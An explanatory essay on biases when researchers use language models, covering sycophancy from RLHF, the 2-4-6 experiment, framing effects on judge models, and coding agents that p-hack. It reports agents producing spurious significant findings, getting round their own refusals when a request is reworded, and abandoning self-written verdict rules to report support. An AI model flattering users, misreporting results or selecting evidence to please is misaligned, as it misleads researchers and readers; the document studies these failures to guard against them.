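Telling a model the location of an error helps it fix the error only if the location is correct. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected more errors when told where the errors were. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, however, the models had to locate the errors themselves, and using those locations as hints reduced GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5%. Hints should therefore come from a test or a person that has confirmed the error.

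Suppose the hypothetical team's script counts timed-out trials as honest. If the model that wrote the script lacks the information that the test tool leaves an empty log after a timeout, the team should attach the tool's manual. If the model had this information but didn't use it, a fresh session may catch the mistake. If the model responds to the criticism by excluding every short log, the team should point out the faulty line and explain which logs the script should exclude.

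To test whether the repair worked, someone on the team can write an artificial log for a timed-out trial and a short but valid log, and state how the script should count each one. The old script should fail this test and the repaired one should pass. If the model writes the test, it may build in the same mistaken assumption about empty logs. The team also has to run the test on the version of the script that produced the published numbers, since a pass on any other version is no evidence that those numbers are correct.

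The write-up itself has no such test, so the team should limit the damage that a revision can do. If 95 of 100 claims are correct, a full rewrite with a 40% repair rate and a 5% damage rate would fix 2 claims and spoil about 5. The team can ask for separate changes and decide on each one:

> Here is a section of a report, along with the script and the logs. List the changes you would make to the section. For each change, quote the original words, give the replacement, and quote the line of the script or log that shows the original is wrong. If you can't find such a line for a change, put that change in a separate list. Do not rewrite the section.

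If someone on the team accepts the 2 good changes and rejects 4 of the 5 bad ones, 96 claims will be correct instead of 92. The team can skip most of the separate list, which will contain matters of style and judgment, where the evidence for self-revision is weakest.

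## Confirmation bias between researcher and model

Someone on the invented team now has to accept or reject each change the model proposes to the write-up. That person hopes the training change worked, and if anyone mentioned this in the conversation, it is in the model's context too. Confirmation bias can come from the model's sycophancy or from the researcher's judgment shifting towards whatever the model wrote first. Either way, the researcher and the model end up agreeing, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

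### How training can reward agreement

Most assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to give those answers higher scores.

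Training can turn people's slight preference for agreeable answers into a strong tendency to agree. Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two equally accurate answers 55% of the time. Reward models usually score answers so that the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, so the agreeable answer scores ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher. At its theoretical optimum, the standard method of training a model on these scores multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, and a model that agreed half of the time would agree 88% of the time.

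Something like this seems to have happened with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that became known for flattery. According to *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (Germani and Spitale, 2026), raters had rewarded cheerful, supportive answers, and the reward model learned to score such answers higher. The general evidence for this explanation is less direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF, but that most measurements show where sycophancy occurs without identifying its cause.

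Germani and Spitale object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters people to gain something, and a model has nothing to gain. They prefer "complacency", meaning a tendency to let the user's claims stand unless something in the training or the request discourages it. They are right that a researcher can change the request more easily than the training.

### Examples that fit a belief

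A model can strengthen a false belief just by choosing which true examples to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who took the examples for a fair sample.

Suppose a person has seen some initial data, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h the probability p(h | d₀). The person picks a hypothesis h* in proportion to these probabilities and mentions it to a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would return an example from the real world. A sycophantic one returns an example d₁ that would be typical if h* were true, so d₁ comes from p(d | h*). The person then updates by Bayes' rule:

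p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum over all the hypotheses is also the probability that the chatbot returns d₁, averaged over the hypotheses the person might have mentioned. When Batista and Griffiths average the updated belief over all the possible examples, this probability cancels the sum and leaves p(h | d₀), the belief before the conversation. On average, people who talk to this chatbot get no closer to the truth, but each person keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis and grows more confident in it.

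For example, suppose that 80% of the team's logs with a tool failure would contain a plain admission if the agent had become more honest, and 20% would if it had only gone silent. Several people think the two explanations are equally likely, but half of them mention honesty to the chatbot and the other half mention silence. A log with an admission raises the probability of honesty from 50% to 80%, and a log without one lowers it to 20%. The people who mentioned honesty get an admission 80% of the time, so their average belief in honesty rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Those who mentioned silence move to 68% for silence. The group's average stays at 50%, whichever explanation is true. After ten logs each, most of these people would be almost certain of one explanation, and about half of them would be wrong.

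If the logs were drawn at random from an agent that really had become more honest, everyone's belief that it had would rise to an average of 68% after one log and approach 100% with more logs.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument with a version of a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. Most people proposed sequences that fitted their guess. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" would try 8-10-12, learn that it followed the rule, and feel more confident, although the actual rule was only that the numbers had to increase.

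In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. The 557 participants, recruited online, each completed three rounds. In each round they saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. The chatbot was told to choose only sequences that fitted the true rule, but how it chose them differed between the five groups.

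| Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Show a sequence that breaks the guess (2-8-14 for "goes up by 2") | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Show a sequence that fits the guess (8-10-12 for "goes up by 2") | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no further instructions | 5.9% |

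People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those who used the chatbot with its default behaviour, and their confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points. Confidence fell by 20.6 points among people who saw sequences that did not fit their guess, and rose by 9.5 points among those who saw sequences that did. It also rose by 5.4 points among people who used the default chatbot, even though about 94% of them were wrong.

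The strongest result is the difference of 23.6 percentage points between random sequences and the default chatbot (95% confidence interval 13 to 34). The smaller differences are much less certain. Sequences that broke the guess did not help significantly more than sequences that fitted it (p = 0.14). Batista and Griffiths call the default chatbot equivalent to the one that deliberately confirmed guesses, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate.

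In the random group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw fitting sequences. This uneven dropout probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if 16% of the random group had left without a final guess and none of them would have found the rule, about 25% of the whole group would still have found it.

Surprisingly, random sequences did much better than sequences chosen to contradict the participant. This may be because 2-8-14 rules out "goes up by 2" but still fits another narrow guess, "goes up by equal steps". A random sequence such as 40-6-18 rules out both. A researcher who asks a model for counterexamples may likewise get examples that refute the exact wording of a hypothesis but not a close variant.

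Removing the praise wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the default chatbot did no better than the one told to flatter. People are also bad at noticing the bias. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which participants rated agreeable models as less biased and the models' answers as better.

The task is a short, abstract game with nothing at stake, and a scientist with a month to work would look for more evidence than three sequences. But the scientist would have the same problem if the model chose all of that evidence.

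### Users who argue for a hypothesis

Stating an opinion can be enough to change a model's answer. In an experiment that Batista and Griffiths cite, a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average.

Arguing for an opinion sways a model more than asking about it. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 play users who discussed 38 contested claims with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. For each claim, one user supported it, one opposed it and one was undecided. In half of the conversations the users kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and in the other half they only debated and never asked for it. Another model then classified the assistant's last answer. An assistant counted as sycophantic on a claim if it agreed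 with both the supporter and the opponent.

The median assistant was sycophantic on 50% of the claims when users asked for its opinion and on 79% when users argued with it. Both kinds of conversation lasted five turns, so the figures compare two ways of talking to a model and don't measure how far it shifts during one conversation. The medians differ by a factor of about 1.6, less than the two- to threefold increase that Nogueira and colleagues describe.

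The choice of model mattered more than the style of conversation. When users argued, Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 95% of the claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 8%. Kimi K2 was slightly less sycophantic under argument than under direct questions (24% versus 32%). Most of the claims concerned values or policy, where it can be reasonable to concede a good point. Some assistants also gave way on vaccines, climate change and evolution, which is more worrying.

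A researcher usually brings the model a possible cause rather than a political opinion. Marozzo and Liò (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* with an agent that diagnoses faults in machines, plumbing and electrical equipment. The agent asks questions and keeps a list of possible causes. It records the user's observations, such as "The pump hums but does not start", separately from guesses, such as "I think the valve is faulty", which it treats only as candidates.

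In ten cases, Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess about the cause to the user's description. Their agent's average score fell from 80 to 76 out of 100, and it chose the suggested wrong cause twice. With only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. They gave the misleading guesses only to their own agent, so the test doesn't show whether keeping guesses apart from observations made the agent harder to mislead.

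Sycophantic advice does not always make decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) gave 1,500 participants decision problems from 30 areas of economics and related fields, and asked which way they were leaning before they consulted a model. The model's advice favoured that leaning. Flattery would be expected to push people's decisions further apart, but the conversations brought them closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Perhaps the advice contained enough general information to outweigh its slant. In the 2-4-6 task, by contrast, the chatbot gave participants no information except the sequences it chose. A team that tells a model what result it hopes for is probably less likely to be misled when it asks how a statistical test works than when it asks for the logs that best illustrate that result.

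### Wording that changes the verdict

A researcher can reveal a preferred answer without stating an opinion. Asking "What evidence supports the view that the agent became more honest?" invites a different answer from asking what evidence challenges that view, even though both questions concern the same claim.

In *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, Kim and Torr (2025) rewrote questions from several standard tests in this way. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral 7B answered 64% correctly with the original wording, 57% with positive wording and 52% with negative. It answered only 30% of the questions correctly in all three versions. Llama 3.1 8B answered between 43% and 52% correctly in each version but only 4% in all three. If its three answers had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 11%, so the wording seems to have reversed many of them.

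Having four copies of the model debate the question and vote made this worse. The share of questions that Mistral answered correctly in all three versions fell from 30% to 12%. On a set of yes-or-no questions, debate helped two of the three models slightly and hurt the third. Copies of one model respond the same way to a leading question, so they can do little to correct one another.

These were small models from 2024, and larger ones may be steadier. *DeFrame* (2026) found that the gap between positive and negative wording generally shrank as models grew, although not in every setting, and its tests concerned social bias. But loaded terms and premises still shifted the stance of all ten models in *Framing the Narrative* (2026), and three different judging models each confirmed every shift. *FramingQA* (2026) supplied the same facts each time and found inconsistent answers in law, medicine,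 finance and robotics depending on whether the question named the right option or a wrong one.

Wording also affects models that act as judges. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that a simple program could predict a judge's verdict well above chance by reading only a criterion from the judge's rubric, without seeing the answer being judged. Criteria that contained words such as "not" tended to receive negative verdicts. When the researchers reversed a criterion's meaning, the judge often gave the same verdict, so at least one of the two verdicts must have been wrong.

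Even the style of a prompt can change a judge model's verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on the same ten questions, using two prompts that meant the same thing. One began "You are an impartial judge" and the other asked for a "fair and unbiased evaluator". On several questions, the majority verdict over 20 trials changed with the prompt. Ten questions are enough to show that the effect exists, but too few to show how common it is.

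A claim and its negation make a cleaner test than two paraphrases. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that a reader might legitimately interpret two paraphrases differently, whereas a claim and its negation have a known logical relation. The team can ask a critic whether each of 50 old write-ups supports its conclusion, then ask in a new session whether each one fails to support it. If the critic answers yes 40 times to the first question and 25 times to the second, it has contradicted itself on at least 15 write-ups, because 40 + 25 is 15 more than 50. The team should ignore its verdicts on those write-ups, because they depend more on the question than on the write-up. A critic can pass this test and still be consistently wrong, so the team also needs to measure the likelihood ratio on write-ups of known quality.

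### When the researcher follows the model

Siddique gives four reasons why reading a model's list of hazards first can narrow a reviewer's own search. The list suggests which kinds of hazard count. Checking its entries takes time the reviewer could spend looking for other hazards. A reviewer who finds something the model missed may doubt the finding. And a manager who sees a complete-looking list after five minutes may cut the time for the review.

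Siddique turns this into a formula for the share of all hazards that a team finds when the model goes first:

m + (1 − m) × [1 − (1 − a × t × h)^k]

Here m is the share the model finds, h is the share one person would find alone, t is the share of the normal time that remains, and k is the number of reviewers. The factor a combines the first three reasons. Siddique assumes that 80% of the possible hazards stay in view, that 30% of the effort goes into looking for new ones, and that reviewers keep 70% of the findings the model lacks, so a = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. If the model finds 65%, a person alone would find 85%, and 60% of the time remains, one reviewer raises the total only to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, which is less than the person would have found alone.

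When the person goes first, the model only looks for what is missing:

h + (1 − h) × c × (1 − v) × m

The person accepts a share c of the model's valid suggestions, and v measures how much the person's list narrows the model's search. With c = 0.7 and v = 0.3, the total is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65, or 90%.

In the third arrangement, people and the model work separately and someone merges the lists. In the fourth, people do all the analysis, and the model only formats it and checks it against standards. The table also includes figures calculated from Siddique's formulas so that the first and third arrangements can be compared.

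| Order of work | One reviewer | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Model first, then people review its list | 68% (published) | 73% |
| People and model separately, then merge | 84% | 88% (published) |
| People only, model formats and cross-checks | 84% (published) | no formula |
| Person first, then model looks for gaps | 90% (published) | no formula |

Siddique chose all of these parameters for illustration and says nobody has measured them in safety work. The published comparison is also uneven, with one reviewer working after the model (68%) and three working separately from it (88%). With equal numbers of reviewers, the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 15 or 16.

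Other features of the formulas favour one arrangement or another. Only the formula for separate work deducts points, 12 of them, for blind spots that people and the model share. As a result, it predicts that merging one person's list with the model's finds 84% of the hazards, less than the 85% on that person's list alone. Merging can't remove hazards from a list, so the formula must be wrong in this case.

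Time matters even more. Siddique's calculation cuts the reviewer's time by 40% when the model goes first but not when the person does, although Siddique writes that time pressure applies in both cases. With the same cut, the person's own share falls from 85% to 51% and the total from 90% to 67%, about the same as for model-first work. By these formulas, writing one's own list first is useful only if the team allows time for it.

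Siddique also calculates what share of all hazards the model must find before reviewing its list is no worse than working alone. The published threshold is 74%, but the formula gives 84%. The order of work would matter much less with a model that good, but no study has measured whether current models are.

The formulas are best read as a list of things to measure. The most important assumption is that a reviewer who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards finds only 30% as many as one who spends all of it. People tend to find the obvious hazards early, so the true loss may be smaller.

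### Measured over-reliance

The best-known measurement comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants, which Siddique cites. On tasks beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it performed 19 percentage points worse than those who didn't, though it helped on other tasks. The experiment shows that people can trust a model too much, but it didn't compare different orders of doing the work.

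*First Impressions* (2026) compared how early AI text and early human text influence shoppers. Participants read an AI summary of a product either before or after other users' reviews. The summary changed their opinion of the product and their intention to buy it more when they read it first, and reading the reviews afterwards did not fully undo the effect. The reviews had the same influence in either position. Early AI text therefore seems to anchor people in a way that early human text does not, at least when they are judging products.

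*Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. This supports Siddique's concern about shorter reviews, but not the assumed size of the loss.

### Working rules and the evidence for them

**It is better to write your own list before reading the model's.** The shopping experiment supports this rule, and so does research Siddique cites, in which interfaces that made people think before relying on an AI's answer reduced over-reliance. Nobody has yet tested the rule on hazard lists or rival hypotheses. It adds little work, since each person on the team can spend 30 minutes on a list and save it before anyone opens the model's. If the schedule is too tight for that, one list written with enough time is better than three hurried ones.

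**Hiding who wrote the work and which result you want can reduce bias.** In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), models compared two answers, one labelled as an expert's and the other as of unknown origin. Swapping the labels changed how often the judge chose the first answer by 18 percentage points. Swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7 points. Judges also favoured answers with a recent date. Their written explanations almost never mentioned the labels, so reading them will rarely reveal this bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that showing a judge the previous score also compromises its independence.

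The team can remove names, dates and earlier verdicts from the write-up, and replace "our new honesty training" with "change X". To test whether its preference still affects the verdict, the team can send the same write-up in separate sessions with three different opening sentences. In one it hopes the change worked, in another it doubts it, and in the third it gives no opinion. If the verdict changes to match the opening sentence, the team needs a different critic.

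**Ask for both cases in separate sessions.** Researchers have tested the reasons for this rule but not the rule itself. Kim and Torr's results show why one leading question isn't enough. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers steer its later ones, to a degree that varies with the model and the system prompt, so a case against the hypothesis may come out weaker if the model has just argued for it. The team could send this request in one session:

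> Here are the logs from two batches of trials. List the evidence that the agent in batch B admits tool failures more readily than the agent in batch A. Quote the log line for each point.

In the other session, the team would ask for evidence that the agent in batch B does not admit failures more readily. Both answers will probably sound convincing, because the team asks for only one side each time. The team should use the answers to find logs worth reading and ignore which list is longer.

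**Choosing examples at random** has the largest measured effect of these rules, the fivefold difference in the 2-4-6 experiment, although that experiment was a game. If the team has 10,000 customer sessions, a short program can pick 100 at random. Asking the model for "typical" sessions leaves the choice to the model, and asking for "sessions that challenge our hypothesis" may only rule out the exact version of the hypothesis that the team wrote down.

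**One rule is to ask what result would change the verdict.** Marozzo and Liò tested something close to this. Before their agent considers each answer from the user, a separate step names an observation that would weaken the leading explanation and writes a question to look for it. If the leading explanation for a faulty pump is a permanent blockage, normal flow once the pump has started would count against it. The full agent averaged 79.2 out of 100 over 100 cases, compared with 74.0 without this step. The gain is modest, and the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ran the agent, simulated the user and marked the diagnoses. Still, this rule has better support than most advice about prompts.

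The person should also answer the question before looking at the data. On the earlier assumptions, tools failed in 60 of the trials before the training change, and the agent admitted the failure in 36 of them (60%). If tools also failed in 60 trials after the change, a more honest agent should admit about 48 failures (80%), while an agent that only went silent where it would have made a false report should still admit about 36. The team could agree to drop the honesty explanation if the rate rises by less than 10 percentage points. With so few failures, chance alone would put the result on the wrong side of that threshold about 12% of the time, whichever explanation is true. A team that can't accept that risk should run more trials before it counts the admissions, because afterwards it will be tempted to change the threshold.

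## Self-serving framing in data analysis

Self-serving framing means describing or selecting results so that they favour the person who reports them. The team in the invented case can do this without reporting a false number if it counts the admissions first and then moves its threshold to get the verdict it wants.

Self-serving framing can happen when someone chooses an analysis, including which trials to count, which outcome to measure and which test to run, and again when someone states what the result shows. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) calls these stages the design layer and the verdict layer. Choosing another outcome changes the reported number, while writing "a more honest agent" instead of "fewer false reports" changes only how readers interpret it. A colleague can confirm the number by rerunning the code, but this doesn't show whether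 the wording is fair.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between an analyst who fails to find the truth and one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. Even a very capable model can do the second.

### What repeated testing does to a p-value

When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level still gives a p-value below 0.05 one time in 20. P-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a p-value that low. The research-methods blog Data Colada describes a popular version in which a researcher who finds nothing in the full sample looks separately at women, the young or Republicans.

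If an analyst runs k independent tests and none of the effects is real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^k. For 20 tests, that is 64%.

The team could define improvement in at least five ways: false reports per trial, false reports per answer that states a result, plain admissions per tool failure, a severity score for each false report, or the share of tasks with no false report. If the training change did nothing and the five outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one significant improvement would be 1 − 0.975⁵, or 12%, compared with 2.5% for a single outcome. The chance of at least one significant result in either direction would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, but the team is unlikely to publicize results in the wrong direction. The outcomes come from the same trials and are partly correlated, so the real figures for five outcomes would be somewhat lower.

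The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. If the team had tried all five outcomes before reporting the one with p ≈ 0.03, the corrected value would be about 0.15.

Coding agents run many statistical tests without being asked. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a behavioural dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent tested every pairwise correlation and group comparison, and reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities per month (p = 0.019). Even ten variables make 45 pairs. If none of the variables were related, the smallest of 45 independent p-values would average about 0.022, so a "strongest finding" of 0.019 would be unsurprising.

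### Asking an agent for a finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often recent agents report significant results when there is no effect to find. They simulated datasets in which every true effect was zero and asked the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate among the four agents tested. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. A single test, honestly reported, would be significant 5% of the time.

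An analyst reporting the best of several independent tests would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 41 to reach 88%. These are only rough equivalents, because the agents' analyses shared the same data.

Some of the agents tried to correct their own p-values for multiple testing, but this didn't solve the problem. An agent may look through 30 comparisons, pick a promising group of five, and correct for only five. The correction would have to cover every result the agent could have reported had the data looked different, and nobody has a list of those.

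In 640 sessions, Asher and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents analyse data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts, and that the agents refused a direct request for significance as scientific misconduct. But when the researchers reworded the request to sound like good practice, the agents searched systematically through different specifications (combinations of sample, variables and statistical method). The rewording may have worked because it made the request sound innocent. The estimates rose most where the study design left the most choices open. A refusal therefore shows that an agent recognised a request as improper, but gives little assurance about how it will respond when the same request sounds acceptable.

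Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared instructions of different strengths. They ran 4,946 complete analyses with four models on three datasets. Twenty-nine human teams had already used one of these datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

Every AI analyst had to estimate the same quantity, but the instructions came in five versions. One called the hypothesis implausible, one was neutral and one called it plausible. The fourth asked for supporting analyses within normal practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most encouraging version, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible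 made a modest difference.

Alizadeh and colleagues found much the same with newer models. When the researchers told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the agents' average estimates did not change. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found more sycophancy after statements than after questions in conversation, but a stated belief may matter less in a full analysis. The team's instructions for analyzing the data seem to matter more than its stated hopes.

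### Choices made before the statistics

When a model labels the data, the labelling prompt is part of the analysis. In a study that Balani and Panda cite, Baumann and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models. Changing the model or the wording of the prompt could reverse statistical conclusions. Some choices hid real effects, produced false ones, gave an effect the wrong direction or exaggerated its size.

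Researchers who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents have even more freedom. Crainic, Yee and Koh point out in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* that these researchers rarely disclose how they chose the model, persona, framing, randomness setting or number of examples. The paper's own test covered 2,592 combinations across six models.

The invented team has this problem if a model grades the agent's answers. With the current grading prompt, the model counts 24 false reports before the training change and 12 after. With a second prompt that also treats vague claims, such as "everything looks fine", as false reports, it might count 30 and 20. The same z-test gives p ≈ 0.11 for those counts instead of 0.03. Both prompts are defensible, so a team that tried both and kept the first could mislead its readers even if it described its method accurately.

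### The same estimates with a different verdict

Alizadeh and colleagues separated the two layers by asking agents whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) each completed the whole study 20 times under each set of instructions.

With neutral instructions, the agents didn't all use one standard method. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models matched a human team's model on all 174 recorded choices. Codex's models resembled one another much more closely than the human teams' models did, with a median similarity of 0.70 against about 0.45. Alizadeh and colleagues write that Codex equalled the human teams' diversity, but this is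 true only of the number of models. Both agents also chose from a narrower range of country samples than the human teams did.

Despite the different methods, most estimates in all three groups showed no clear effect. The researchers then told the agents to try alternative defensible analyses and pick the results that best fit the hypothesis.

| Agent and instructions | Estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | Runs that conclude it is supported |
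|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's conclusions that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, although about three-quarters of its estimates still did not support it. Someone who compared only the estimates would have thought the instruction had very little effect.

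The estimates may have moved slightly. Claude Code's share of supporting results rose by 7 points in the requested direction, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a real shift of that size. For Codex, significant results against the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the instruction didn't steer Codex's methods, but a search for support would also produce fewer contrary results.

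The finding about verdicts comes from one agent, one question and an explicit instruction to select, so it may not hold elsewhere. Human teams can also draw conclusions that don't match their estimates. In the original study, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in what the teams concluded. Nobody has given human teams the same instruction, so it isn't known whether they would resist it better.

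### Harsh and favourable readings

A team might try to guard against wishful conclusions by asking for brutal criticism. Balani and Panda tested what such requests do when the analysis is finished. They wrote four summaries of invented results. One showed a real effect, and another showed an apparent effect that disappeared after controlling for response length. The other two showed no effect, one in a study large enough to detect an effect and one in a study that was too small.

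A model interpreted each summary 30 times under each of four instructions, for 480 responses in total. Another model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each response reached a wrong conclusion.

| Data in the summary | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for brutal criticism | Request to search for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
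| Effect explained by another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, large enough study | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| No effect, study too small | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

When asked for brutal criticism, the model rejected the real effect, objecting to the sample size, the use of a model as judge, or the uniformity of the effects across tasks. The last objection may have been perceptive, since the data were artificial.

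The result in the bottom right corner is stranger. Despite the search for good news, most of those responses did not claim to have found an effect. Instead, they were too confident that there was none, calling the study's result a clean or credible null when the study was too small to distinguish a missing effect from an undetected one.

These two cells contain only 59 of the 88 wrong conclusions, though Balani and Panda write that they account for nearly all of them. Brutal criticism of the small study accounts for another 21.

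The exact percentages are not very reliable. Each row is based on a single summary, so the 97% means that the model rejected one particular real effect 29 times out of 30. The judge was also inconsistent. In each of the two extreme cells, it marked at least 29 of the 30 responses both as having the wrong conclusion and as having essentially the right conclusion in a slanted tone, which can't both be right.

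Other evidence also suggests that excessive criticism is a risk. Furtmann and Gerard (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked models to review excerpts from methods sections and found almost no false reassurance, even when the user sounded confident or claimed authority. The models more often erred by recommending revisions to methods that were already sound. The rate of this error varied with the company and with whether the researchers used its consumer app or its programming interface.

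Asking a model for harsh criticism can therefore serve someone's interests, just as asking for praise can. A team that dislikes a rival group's result, or wants an excuse to drop an inconvenient one of its own, only has to ask for brutal honesty. In Balani and Panda's test, neutral wording produced one wrong conclusion in 120 responses. Asking for complete honesty didn't help, producing four.

### Fixing the verdict rule beforehand

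A verdict rule specifies which results will count as support before the analysis is run. Claude Code often wrote such rules into its plans, such as requiring at least four of six outcomes to be negative and significant. With neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans contained a rule. None of those 11 runs concluded that the hypothesis was supported, compared with two of the nine runs without a rule.

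The runs that were told to select supporting results weaken this evidence for verdict rules. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules, because 12 of these 20 plans had none and at least 10 of those 12 runs concluded in favour. But 18 of the 20 runs concluded in favour, so at least six of the eight with a rule did too. The number of plans with a rule had fallen only from 11 to 8. The number of conclusions that quoted the rule had fallen further, from 10 to 2, so an agent can easily ignore a rule that it writes and applies itself.

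The team should therefore write the rule itself and have a person or a short program apply it. The rule should allow for an undecided verdict, because otherwise a small study will seem to show that nothing happened. For the share of tool failures that the agent plainly admits, the team could agree on three verdicts:

- "The agent admits more failures" if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change is above zero.
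- "Any rise is smaller than 10 points" if the whole interval is below 10 points.
- "These trials can't decide" in every other case.

If an interval lies wholly between zero and 10 points, both of the first two statements apply.

| Failures admitted before and after | Change (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 60, then 48 of 60 | 20 points (4 to 36) | The agent admits more failures |
| 36 of 60, then 36 of 60 | 0 points (−18 to 18) | These trials can't decide |
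| 180 of 300, then 180 of 300 | 0 points (−8 to 8) | Any rise is smaller than 10 points |

The second and third rows have the same rates, but only the larger study can rule out a meaningful rise. If the team writes the table before running the trials, they can also see that 60 failures per batch will rarely be enough for a negative answer.

A rule can still be too lenient. When instructed to select supporting results, Codex more often wrote rules that accepted either of two measures, which gave two chances for a false positive. The team should also choose the outcome, exclusions and grading prompt in advance. Otherwise it can apply a strict rule to whichever of its five outcomes looks best.

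### Keeping every analysis

Fixing everything in advance would waste much of what an agent is good at, since it can notice a pattern that nobody thought to look for. The team can let it explore, as long as readers can see how much exploring it did:

> Here are the logs from two batches of trials, A and B, and an analysis plan. Run the planned analysis first and save the result. You may then try other analyses. Number them in order, save the code and result of each one, including any you abandon, and label them all "exploratory". Do not write a conclusion.

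Saved code makes published numbers much easier to check. Alizadeh and colleagues asked Codex and Claude Code to reproduce 72 published coefficients. With the original code, both agents matched every coefficient except where the published table contained a misprint. With only the description of the methods and the published results, Codex matched 39% exactly and Claude Code less than 1%, partly because four decisions about the sample appeared only in the code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested both agents on 54 papers with their replication files, and Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Rerunning someone's analysis is becoming easier, but it can't reveal analyses that nobody saved.

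A full log also allows an audit. Bertran and colleagues had a model read the complete transcript of every run and exclude those with invalid methods or invented results. It excluded 57% of the runs that were encouraged to p-hack, compared with 23% of the neutral ones. Excluding these runs narrowed the gap in results between instructions but didn't close it, because many of the steered analyses were individually defensible.

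The log is harder to interpret than it looks. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica describes having Claude Code rerun one of her own studies with many variations. The agent reported the share of variations with significant results. She explains that this share means very little because the variations are not a random sample of anything. In the invented case, an agent could run 40 versions of the one analysis that favours the team and two versions of each rival analysis, then report that most analyses agree.

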